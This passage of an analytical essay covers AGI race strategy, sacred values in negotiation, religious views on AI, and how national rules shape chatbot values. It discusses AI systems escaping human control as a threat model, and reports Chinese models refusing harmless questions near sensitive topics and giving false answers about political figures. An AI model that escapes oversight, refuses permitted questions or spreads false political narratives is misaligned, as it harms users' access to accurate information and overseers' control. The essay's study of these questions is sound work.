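| 0.8 | 80 points |

In the last row, the government would accept an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of winning instead of the certainty that a rival wins safely. This seemingly irrational choice follows from rating the rival's success four fifths of the way from its own success to disaster.

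Suppose two American officials agree that racing would add 20 points to the chance of a safe American win and 10 points to the chance of catastrophe. The break-even enmity is then one third, so an official who puts e at 0.2 should oppose racing and one who puts it at 0.5 should support it. Technical evidence would change the first official's mind only if it showed that the extra risk was below 5 points, and the second's only if it showed that the risk was above 20. Smaller corrections would leave them disagreeing, and they might well think the disagreement was about AI safety even though it came from their different values of e.

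The number e also combines several guesses. Suppose an official thinks a Chinese victory would lead either to a permanent world dictatorship, which he rates at 0.9 on the enmity scale, or to a world that China dominates but where other countries still govern themselves, which he rates at 0.1. His e is 0.18 if he puts the chance of dictatorship at 10%, and 0.58 if he puts it at 60%. Most of the difference between a cautious official and a reckless one can therefore come from their estimates of this chance, for which there is very little evidence.

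The dispute is also about how likely each side is to lose control of its system. Suppose racing raises the American chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%, but hurry raises the risk of losing control of the winning system from 5% to 10%, whoever builds it. Racing is then worthwhile for the United States only if enmity is above about 0.24. If a Chinese system would instead carry a 15% risk whether or not the United States raced, as Amodei's remark about careless Chinese projects might suggest, that threshold falls to about 0.09. An American who distrusts Chinese engineering can therefore favour racing with hardly any ideological objection to China.

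But if China responds by racing too, the American chance of finishing first may stay at 50%. Racing then adds risk and makes a safe American win less likely, so it doesn't benefit the US at any level of enmity from 0 to 1.

The test gives a different result for chip controls than for faster development. If controls improve America's chances without making American companies less careful, they pass at almost any level of enmity. The main doubt is whether China would respond in a way that adds risk. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

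### An AI that serves nobody

Tegmark rejects the coalition plan because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas an arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser. If both sides waited until they could build AGI safely, and each had an even chance of being first, America would have a 50% chance of a safe win. If racing raised its chance of finishing first to 70%, but any system built in a race had an 80% chance of escaping control, its chance of a safe win would fall to 14%. Under these assumptions, even a government that considered a Chinese victory as bad as extinction should refuse to race.

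Tegmark instead proposes that countries develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and require quantitative proof of safety before anyone builds AGI. Regulators already ask for such figures for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He expects the United States and China to adopt these rules out of self-interest, without needing to trust each other.

The plan works if both governments share his estimate of the danger. A government that thinks the risk is 5% will see its rival's rules as an opportunity. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that loss of control is possible, but they think careful developers can probably avoid it and would have more time to do so with a longer lead. Their argument depends on the leader being willing to use that time, which competition from other companies at home may prevent.

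Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing undermines safety research. A test that shows a model to be dangerous is of little use if the developer can't stop without falling behind. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Even successful safety research would not rule out a preventive war or the deliberate misuse of an obedient AGI.

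They start their own game with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then reduce the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the added risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not be decisive. They ask readers to take only the ranking of the payoffs seriously. Racing is never the worse choice with these new payoffs. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

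Their conclusion therefore also depends on restraint by one state making its rival less likely to race. In this game, if a rival has a 10% chance of holding back when a state races, restraint would have to raise that chance above 40% to be worthwhile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint, together with deterrence, agreements, inspections and sanctions, could have a large effect because no state is certain to race. Their opponents think Beijing will do what it planned anyway. Neither prediction about the Chinese government follows from the game's payoffs.

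### A lead that fades

AGI might also give nobody lasting control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability, where a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. Followers can often catch up cheaply by distilling the leader's models or stealing them. People generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of computer security, where the highest level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers.

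Anthropic replies that an advantage in computing power compounds. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and better models help to build their successors. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such rapid self-improvement would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, and that an uncontrolled AI gives its makers no strategic advantage.

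Other critics have attacked what Aschenbrenner calls "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. They point out that the United States lost to the Taliban in Afghanistan despite having vastly better technology, because governments fight most wars for limited aims and with limited resources. They also expect other countries to band together against a dominant state. Bauschard asks what it means to lead in AI when drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers.

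If these critics are right, an American victory would bring less benefit than advocates claim, and a Chinese victory would do less harm, because a Chinese lead would also fade and other countries would also resist China. The argument therefore lowers e as well as the reward for winning. Critics can't consistently use it to claim both that an American lead is worthless and that a Chinese lead would be terrible.

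### Power inside the winning country

The break-even rule assigns a value of 1 to one's own safe win, as if the winning country were certain to remain a democracy. Amodei doesn't assume this. In his January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him and named AI companies as the next tier of risk. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his argument that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that Sam Altman lists two major risks, loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company.

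Anthropic's point about human enforcers also applies to a president who wants to ignore an election result. He needs soldiers and officials to obey him, and AI could replace them. If an American victory had a 20% chance of ending in a tyranny as bad as a Chinese victory, a government with an enmity of 0.5 should accept 16 points of extra catastrophe risk, instead of 20, to raise its chance of winning by 20 points.

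Defenders of a democratic lead can answer that courts, elections, a free press and several competing companies make tyranny much less likely in the United States than in a one-party state. That seems right today, but these checks work slowly and depend on the public knowing what is happening. A government in a race has strong reasons to keep its best systems secret. A faster and more secretive race therefore makes the winner's institutions less reliable as a check on how it uses those systems.

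### Does ideological distance make states enemies?

Mark Haas argues in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005) that states with different ideologies see each other as threats because of those differences. In his account, leaders who disagree deeply about how to organise society fear that the other side's example will encourage opposition at home. They also expect conflict sooner or later, and they misunderstand each other's signals more easily.

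In the 1930s, British and French conservatives tended to see the Soviet Union as a greater danger than Nazi Germany, while the left tended to see Nazi Germany as the greater danger. Power alone does not explain this split well, because politicians in the same country faced the same foreign armies. Nor does it explain well why American fears of the Soviet Union fell in the late 1980s as Gorbachev liberalised it, since Soviet nuclear weapons could still have destroyed the United States.

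John Owen, in *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010), collects about 200 cases since 1510 in which states used force to change or preserve another country's form of government. The cases cluster in periods when the same quarrel divided people across many countries, first between Catholics and Protestants, then between monarchists and republicans, and in the twentieth century among communists, fascists and liberals. This supports the fear that a state with a decisive advantage would impose its own system. Democracies also used force this way, so the record supports Beijing's fear as much as Washington's.

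But states have often set ideology aside. Winston Churchill had long opposed communism, but he offered the Soviet Union help on the day Germany invaded it in June 1941. The United States made its opening to China in 1972 for similar reasons. A shared ideology doesn't guarantee peace either, since Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. This history isn't enough to estimate e, because ideology and power usually change together and there are few great powers.

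In his later book *Frenemies* (2022), Haas finds that a shared danger gives ideological enemies a reason to ally, but that their ideological differences work against the alliance, which often comes late or fails. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union negotiated over an alliance against Germany. The talks failed, partly because of mutual distrust, and Stalin made a pact with Hitler instead. An AI that might escape everyone's control could be a shared danger like the one that united Britain and the Soviet Union in 1941. But Germany had attacked both countries by then, whereas Washington and Beijing would have to act on a forecast, as the governments of 1939 did.

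## Religious and sacred values that cannot be traded

Some people refuse to trade certain things for any gain, and an offer only makes them angrier. The break-even rule instead assumes that a large enough gain can make up for any loss, so a government accepts more risk of catastrophe if racing improves its chance of winning by enough. If a rival's leaders or public refuse to trade something that an AI policy affects, an analyst who adds up their gains and losses will predict the wrong response.

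### How a sacred value differs from a strong preference

In psychology, a sacred value is one that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, which rules out comparing or exchanging it. *Omission and Compromise*, a paper on political groups in Italy, uses this definition and adds that sacred values need not be religious. People can treat a flag or a national holiday as sacred, and a churchgoer may prefer old hymns to new ones without treating the old ones as sacred.

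The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary, such as money, a taboo trade-off. In an experiment he published with colleagues in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital $1 million. They thought worse of him if he saved the child after thinking for a long time than if he did so at once. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time. People objected to his weighing a life against money, even if he then made the choice they wanted.

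People will give up a strong preference if the offer is high enough. A homeowner who refuses $500,000 for a house may accept $2 million. An analyst who mistakes a sacred value for a strong preference will interpret a refusal as haggling and raise the offer, which causes more offence.

An analyst can represent a sacred value as a limit or as a very large weight. With a limit, the actor first rules out every option that violates the value, then chooses among the rest by weighing their benefits and drawbacks. No payment can make the actor reconsider an excluded option. With a weight, the actor counts violating the value as a loss of K, and accepts a deal that violates it only if the gain x is greater than K.

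A large weight and a strict limit differ most when the actor is unsure whether an act violates the value. Suppose a government would gain 10 from training an AI system and sets the weight K at 1 million. It refuses if it sees more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that the training violates the value. If it instead has a strict limit that rules out any chance of a violation, it can do almost nothing. The analyst then has to add a threshold, say 1%, and the government treats a risk of 0.9% as zero. A weight avoids this problem, but it implies that enough money could justify violating the value.

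### What happened when researchers offered money

Some psychologists had called sacred values "pseudosacred" because American students in laboratory studies gave them up fairly easily when keeping them required greater sacrifices. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, objected that the scenarios in those studies were unrealistic. They tested people with a great deal at stake: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

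All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the study. Some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify it, and the researchers called them moral absolutists. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In the first version of one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and absorb no refugees. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third left out the money and had the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. Since no refugees would enter Israel under any version, this concession was meant to be purely symbolic.

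Money reduced opposition among non-absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it increased absolutists' anger and their support for violence against the deal. The symbolic concession reduced absolutists' opposition, although it did not make them more confident that the deal would work. Neither of the simple representations predicts both results.

| | Effect of adding money | Effect of a symbolic concession |
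|---|---|---|
| Limit | None | None |
| Very large weight | Slightly less opposition | None |
| Absolutists in the experiments | More opposition | Less opposition |

A better representation adds two terms, making the deal worth x − K − bx + s, where b is the offense caused by each unit of money and s is the value of the other side's symbolic concession. If K is 100 and b is 1.5, the deal is worth −100 with no payment and −120 with a payment of 40. A symbolic concession worth 30, with no payment, raises the value to −70, so the absolutist still dislikes the deal but has less reason to fight it.

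The measured effects were large. A symbolic concession by Israel cut the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger by 48%, which would lower the share from 40% to 26% if 40% would otherwise have done so. Among settlers, a Palestinian concession cut the odds of intense support for violence by 75%, which would lower a 40% share to 14%. But the deals were hypothetical, and respondents could endorse violence in a survey without consequence. The effect on settlers' average prediction of violent opposition was also only borderline statistically significant.

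Two brain-scan studies offer some further support. They found less activity in regions linked to weighing costs and benefits when people said they would fight and die for a sacred value. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that both studies selected people for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to anyone else.

Some leaders, who matter more in a negotiation than survey participants, talked in the same way. Ginges and colleagues quote two interviews from June 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, wanted Israel to apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948 before any talks about the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, wanted Hamas to recognise Israel as a Jewish state, after which, he said, "we can deal". Neither demand would cost much money, but the other side found each very hard to meet.

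### Dividing what looks indivisible

The stakes in a sacred dispute are often easier to divide than the people involved claim. This weakens the case for bringing back indivisible stakes as an explanation of war, even though absolutists would refuse Powell's coin toss.

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* describes a survey of representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians about the parts of a possible peace agreement. Both publics preferred 55 of 256 combinations to the status quo. The most popular combination would give everyone freedom of movement and access to holy sites, where two groups can both pray even if they cannot both own the site outright. It would also release prisoners and recognise Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people.

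This result is more hopeful than the 2007 experiments partly because it describes whole populations. A deal can please the average person on both sides and still enrage a minority willing to kill to stop it. In 1995 an Israeli law student who believed that God's law forbade giving up land murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, who had signed the Oslo accords with the Palestinians. The survey also found that exposure to violence makes agreement less likely, so attacks by a minority may make the majority less willing to settle.

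### A nuclear programme becomes sacred

Jerusalem has been holy for thousands of years, but a value can also become sacred quickly. *Emerging sacred values in Iran* (2009) suggested that this is most likely when an issue involves identity and sovereignty, using Iran's nuclear programme as a test case.

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) followed this up in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program* with an online survey of 1,997 Iranians, asking 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. Participants who said that Iran should not stop the programme "no matter how great the benefits are" counted as holding a sacred value. They made up 14% of the energy group and 13% of the weapons group.

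Participants then read one of three deals. In the basic version, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and hand their facilities to the United Nations. The second version added $40 billion for Iran, and the third added a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused. Among people in the energy group who held a sacred value, adding the money or the threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from Iranians, by similar amounts. People without a sacred value reacted about equally to all three versions.

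Money and threats did not backfire in the weapons group. Dehghani and colleagues link this to the position of the Iranian government, which claimed a right to nuclear energy, while many religious leaders said using nuclear weapons was forbidden. However, a direct test of the difference between the groups fell short of statistical significance, and only 75 people in the weapons group held a sacred value, compared with 193 in the energy group. The sample was also 83% male and mostly university-educated, and 44% of the energy group lived outside Iran, so the 14% is not an estimate for the whole country.

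### Could national AI become sacred?

The Iranian results apply to AI only by analogy, but some conditions are similar. Participants rated nuclear energy higher than nuclear weapons as a national value, a religious duty and a condition for other countries respecting Iran. Iran's leaders called the programme an "inalienable" right. China uses similar language when it demands that every country have an equal right to develop and use AI, and American chip controls give the Chinese public an outside pressure to resent, as sanctions did in Iran. Chinese schools also teach that foreign powers humiliated the country for a century because it was technologically weak.

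The strongest reason to doubt that the Chinese public holds national AI sacred is that people trade AI all the time. Moonshot rents computing power abroad, American start-ups switch to Chinese models to save money, and Chinese companies buy American chips when they can. If national AI were sacred to the Chinese public, some of this would cause outrage. But Iranians also bought foreign goods while holding sacred their right to a nuclear programme. The Chinese equivalent would be the right to develop AI without foreign permission, and renting servers in Malaysia does not give up that right.

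Researchers could test this by asking people in China and the United States the question used in Iran, with "nuclear energy" changed to "advanced AI". They could then pair a proposed halt with a payment or a threat and see whether approval falls. Even a small share of absolutists could matter if it included senior officials or the ruling party's most loyal supporters. In Iran, people who held the nuclear program as a sacred value tended to be closer to the regime.

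### Is religion a cover for interests?

The same results could also support the sceptical view that governments invent sacred values when it suits them. Iran's finance minister compared the sanctions to the boycott that non-Muslim Arabs imposed on the Prophet Muhammad and his followers. Sacred values were more common among participants inside Iran (15%) than abroad (10%), and within Iran, in rural provinces (18%) than in urban ones (13%). People in urban provinces were probably less exposed to the government's message. It is unclear from the survey whether that message created the value or whether devout people were already drawn to the regime.

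A government has good reason to use religion in this way. The University of Michigan's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* reports research by Atran and Ginges finding that religion increases trust within a group and may increase conflict with others. Both effects help a government that wants sacrifices from its people.

The best test of a government's religious commitments is what it does when they conflict with its interests. In July 2019, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and other Muslim-majority states signed a letter praising China's human rights record, even though China was detaining very large numbers of Muslims in Xinjiang. These governments evidently valued their ties with China more than religious solidarity.

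In March 2022, by contrast, the Taliban broke a promise to reopen secondary schools to girls. They kept the ban even after the World Bank put $600 million of projects in Afghanistan on hold. Some Afghans and many Muslim scholars reject the Taliban's religious argument, and the ban may help the leadership hold its movement together. But a government that wanted only money and recognition would have opened the schools.

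Iran fits neither pattern neatly. In 1988 Ayatollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire with Iraq after years of presenting the war as a sacred duty, comparing the decision to drinking poison. The duty seems to have carried a very large weight that the war's losses finally exceeded. In 2015 Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions, but kept the right to enrich uranium on its own soil. Under the survey's deals, Iran would have given up the whole programme. The government may have treated the right to enrich as a limit while being willing to bargain over the quantity.

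A government that invents a sacred value for bargaining may be unable to compromise on it without losing its supporters, once enough of them believe in it. Analysts therefore need to ask not only whether a leader is sincere, but also who holds the value and what they can do to a leader who betrays it. *What Sustains Wars* takes a similarly mixed view, warning that attempts to buy off committed fighters could backfire but accepting that ordinary calculation also plays a part in contests for power and resources.

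### What religious bodies ask of AI

The most detailed official religious text on AI is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from its departments for doctrine and for culture. It supports technology in general and does not call for a ban on AGI, which it treats as hypothetical. It says control over AI systems may weaken as they learn more independently, and that the danger some researchers call existential "demands serious attention". But it describes misuse by malicious people as the more immediate concern.

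Some of the note's demands look like limits, including that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being and that people should always avoid passing AI off as a person. Others leave room for judgement, such as the call for the highest ethical scrutiny of AI in weapons.

Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution with a letter on the rights of workers, and the new pope saw AI as a comparable challenge to human dignity, justice and labour. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2026, he criticised political and military leaders who hand decisions about life and death to machines.

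Other faiths have joined the Vatican in the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, a United Nations agency and the Italian government signed in February 2020. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Muslim and Jewish bodies from Abu Dhabi and Israel signed in January 2023. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) records 16 more signatories at Hiroshima in July 2024, where Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh, Shinto, Confucian and Bahá'í leaders took part.

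The organisers claim too much when they conclude that the Rome Call represents most people on the planet because 85% of people identify with a religion. Few believers had any say in the signing, and many have probably never heard of it. The principles are also broad enough for Microsoft to accept. They don't mention AGI, and the closest they come to loss of control is the rule that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. The text starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the kind of basis that, according to the 2018 workshop, China might not share.

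American evangelicals have been more specific. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published a statement of principles denying that people can hand moral responsibility to a machine, in war or elsewhere. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two pastors who had advised President Trump, wrote to him supporting powerful AI tools but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control, a distinction close to Tegmark's.

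These objections put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing. Evangelicals make up about a quarter of American adults and are among Trump's most loyal voters, whereas the Chinese Communist Party is officially atheist and supervises the religious bodies it permits. If American believers came to treat superintelligence as forbidden, the argument that China will otherwise build it first might not persuade them and could even offend them, much as the money offended the absolutists.

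### Should people make human-like minds?

The religious leaders who signed the Rome Call agree that people are responsible for what machines do, but their traditions differ on whether a machine could have a mind and whether it would be wrong to build one that did.

The Vatican holds that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, because human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body and a soul. In its view, nobody could make a human mind in a computer, and the sin is to pretend otherwise. It considers people who turn to AI as something greater than themselves to be committing idolatry, and says they end up worshipping humanity's own work. The Southern Baptist statement holds that God alone can create life and that AI will never have the worth of a human being.

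Jewish tradition has stories of people making an artificial man. In the Talmud, the scholar Rava creates one and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who finds that he cannot speak and returns him to dust. The passage does not condemn Rava. Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi decided that such a being could not count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. Later rabbis have used these texts to discuss AI, but the texts give more guidance on a machine's legal status than on whether to build it.

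In a well-known saying, the Prophet Muhammad warns that on Judgement Day God will order makers of images to breathe life into them, which they will be unable to do. Some scholars take this as a warning against imitating creation, which could apply to humanlike robots. However, scholars disagree about how far the ban on images extends, and many accept images that serve a useful purpose. The Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic world, launched in 2024, supports developing AI in line with Islamic values. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority helped to produce it, and the kingdom wants to become an AI power, so a sceptic could ask here too whether religious values are a cover for national interests.

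No single authority speaks for Hindus or Buddhists. Hindu priests consecrate statues by inviting a deity to be present in them, so the idea of spirit in a manufactured object is familiar to Hindus. It does not follow that a computer could think. In talks with scientists published in 1992, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer under the right conditions. In 2019 a Zen temple in Kyoto installed a robot to preach as Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion.

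A Buddhist who thinks a machine might suffer has a reason against building or deleting it. That reason doesn't apply on the Vatican's view, which holds that a machine cannot suffer. Both could support a ban on AI that passes for human, but they would disagree about how to treat a system that showed convincing signs of distress.

### A group that welcomed catastrophe

A few religious groups have hoped for disasters that other people want to prevent. In 1984 Shoko Asahara founded a small yoga school in Japan that became Aum Shinrikyo, and he built its teaching from Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas. In 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament and all lost. He increasingly taught that a world war was coming, that his followers would survive it to build a new world, and that killing people could save them from bad karma.

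On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. An earlier attack in the city of Matsumoto killed eight. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and it recruited science and engineering graduates for its weapons work.

Even an actor with an enmity above 1 would rather win than see a disaster, but in Asahara's prophecy, disaster itself had positive value. A threat of mass destruction could not deter someone who believed the prophecy, and neither payments nor symbolic concessions would remove that person's reason to attack. The remaining defense is to find such people early and keep dangerous tools away from them.

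Even Aum had ordinary motives. Its leaders knew the police were planning raids, and the most common explanation of the subway attack is that they hoped to disrupt the raids. Most members knew nothing about the weapons. The arrests of Asahara and his inner circle ended the attacks, although successor groups still exist.

The group also failed in several earlier attempts to kill people, despite having money and graduates among its members. A capable AI model without safeguards could supply some of the expertise that such a group lacks, so publishing model weights is more dangerous than it would be if every user wanted to survive. One case shows that such a group can exist, but it is weak evidence of how often others will appear.

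Japan recognised Aum as a religion in 1989, which is partly why the police were slow to investigate it. The Japanese state had persecuted religious groups before 1945, and many people were determined to prevent a repeat. Freedom of worship is also a sacred value for many people, and a government that respects it may be slower to detect a group like Aum.

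## The values that rival states build into their AI systems

Several governments now write some of their moral or religious values into laws on AI systems. Systems built in Beijing, Doha and San Francisco can therefore give different answers to the same question about politics or religion. Some of the difference is deliberate, and researchers have begun to measure it.

### What the rules require

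China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires them to adhere to the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony, but also democracy and freedom as the Communist Party understands them. The article also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

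*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes how companies prove that they comply. A developer submits a test of 2,000 questions, and its model must either refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90% of them. The model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The companies probably write those harmless questions themselves, so a model can pass and still refuse many innocent questions near a sensitive topic. By November 2025, 611 services had registered. The 2023 wording still applied in 2026, but a national standard replaced the earlier technical document on testing in November 2025.

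The American order of July 2025 is much narrower. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), a summary from an archive of AI laws, the order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers, but national security systems can get exceptions. The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures.

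A Chinese company cannot launch its product if it ignores the Measures, while a company that ignores the American order loses the federal government as a customer. But the government is a large customer, and a company that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model may change the one everybody uses. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as an example of biased ideology. Social Science Space's *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* (2025) argues that it is contradictory to demand unbiased AI while dictating how it should discuss one side of an American political dispute.

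Qatar's communications ministry sponsored *Fanar* (2025), a set of Arabic AI models with a separate component for religious questions. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which sends questions about Islamic law, inheritance or prayer times to specialised programs. A filter trained on 468,000 examples checks answers for harm and for fit with Arab culture. The developers say that owning the whole system allows "alignment with national values" without depending on outside AI providers.

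That independence is limited because the main language model is a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 3. The first Fanar included a small model trained from scratch, but the second does not. Qatar had 256 advanced chips for the whole project, and Arabic makes up only about 0.5% of the text on the web. A small state can adjust a foreign model's values more easily than it can build a model without them.

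Chinese developers justify their own tests in a similar way. China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025) reports that the makers of two common Chinese benchmarks say they correct a bias towards Western languages and values. Washington, Beijing and Doha can all describe their work as removing someone else's bias.

### How models describe political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, they then gave each description back to the same model and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person from "very negative" to "very positive". This is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire,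 where small changes in wording can change a model's answers.

American models prompted in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. On a scale from progressive to conservative and nationalist, the two Arabic-oriented models were at the conservative and nationalist end. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was at the progressive end when prompted in French or Spanish. This scale accounts for 54.7% of the variation between models and languages.

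This figure shows that the differences follow a pattern, but not that they are large. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter when so many people use the models. The method may also hide part of the difference, because a model that treats a slanted description as normal will rate its own slanted text as neutral.

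Models from the same country also differ. In the United States, Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive values, while xAI's Grok favoured figures who stress national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's, which seems to be aimed at an international market. All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rankings may no longer hold.

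### Refusals and official phrases

A model can also refuse to answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When prompted in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the others refused at most 2.8% of the time. CEIAS gives the Chinese range as 30–60%, which leaves out ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least. The version of ChatGLM tested came out before the 2023 Measures took effect, so its low rate may mean that the rules increase refusals, though one model is not much evidence.

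Refusals alone can be a poor guide to censorship, because models also give false answers, which readers may believe and are less likely to notice than a refusal. BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, but only 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate. DeepSeek refused 36%, and 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

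Pan and Xu also checked whether the gap in refusals arose because Chinese models were worse or were trained on different text. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which neither explanation predicts. They caution that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the difference.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones for the US government in September 2025. It found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This part of the evaluation used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in only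 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

The evaluator has a stake in the result. In the announcement, the US commerce secretary called the Chinese models "adversary AI" and said the results showed that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The test also used only Chinese party narratives, so it cannot detect a model that repeats Washington's official line. The finding about DeepSeek may be sound, but it does not show that the American models are neutral.

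In April 2026, CEIAS tested how four Chinese models discuss other countries' politics, asking each the same 40 questions about 36 countries and analysing Taiwan separately. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The question's topic triggered such shifts, rather than the country's relations with China. The models almost always answered questions about food or geography normally, except when the questions were about Taiwan.

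### What the language and the questions change

The table shows how often models gave answers in line with the party's position. The measures differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Model | Source and measure | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, party talking points | 7% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | CEIAS, ten most sensitive topics | 41% | 83% |
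| DeepSeek V3.2 | CEIAS, ten most sensitive topics | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | CEIAS, ten most sensitive topics | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | CEIAS, ten most sensitive topics | about 14% | about 14% |

Testing GLM-5 only in English would suggest that it was nearly free of party messaging. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots answered over 100 prompts almost identically in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. One possible reason is that the prompts were so sensitive that the chatbots refused or gave the official line in every language. Consumer chatbots may also have extra filters that the models in the table lacked.

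The results depend just as much on the choice of questions. Pan and Xu chose theirs in June 2023, largely from events and pages that the Chinese government had censored, so their refusal rates describe a hard test rather than ordinary use. CEIAS's average for the ten most sensitive topics is 24% in English, but across all 40 topics it flagged 551 of 5,760 answers, just under 10%. It also asked each question only once, used Anthropic's Claude to score the answers, and included no American models for comparison.

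Questionnaires also make a model choose from fixed answers, which Rozado (2025) points out in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* doesn't reflect how people use it. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the set-up can also change the results. With neutral prompts, the results for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 did not clearly differ between English, Spanish and French. When the testers told it to answer as a supporter of one of five Argentine political movements, the results differed clearly between languages for four of the five.

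### Values that no developer chose

American models also give answers that Beijing would prefer. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an obvious reason to want that.

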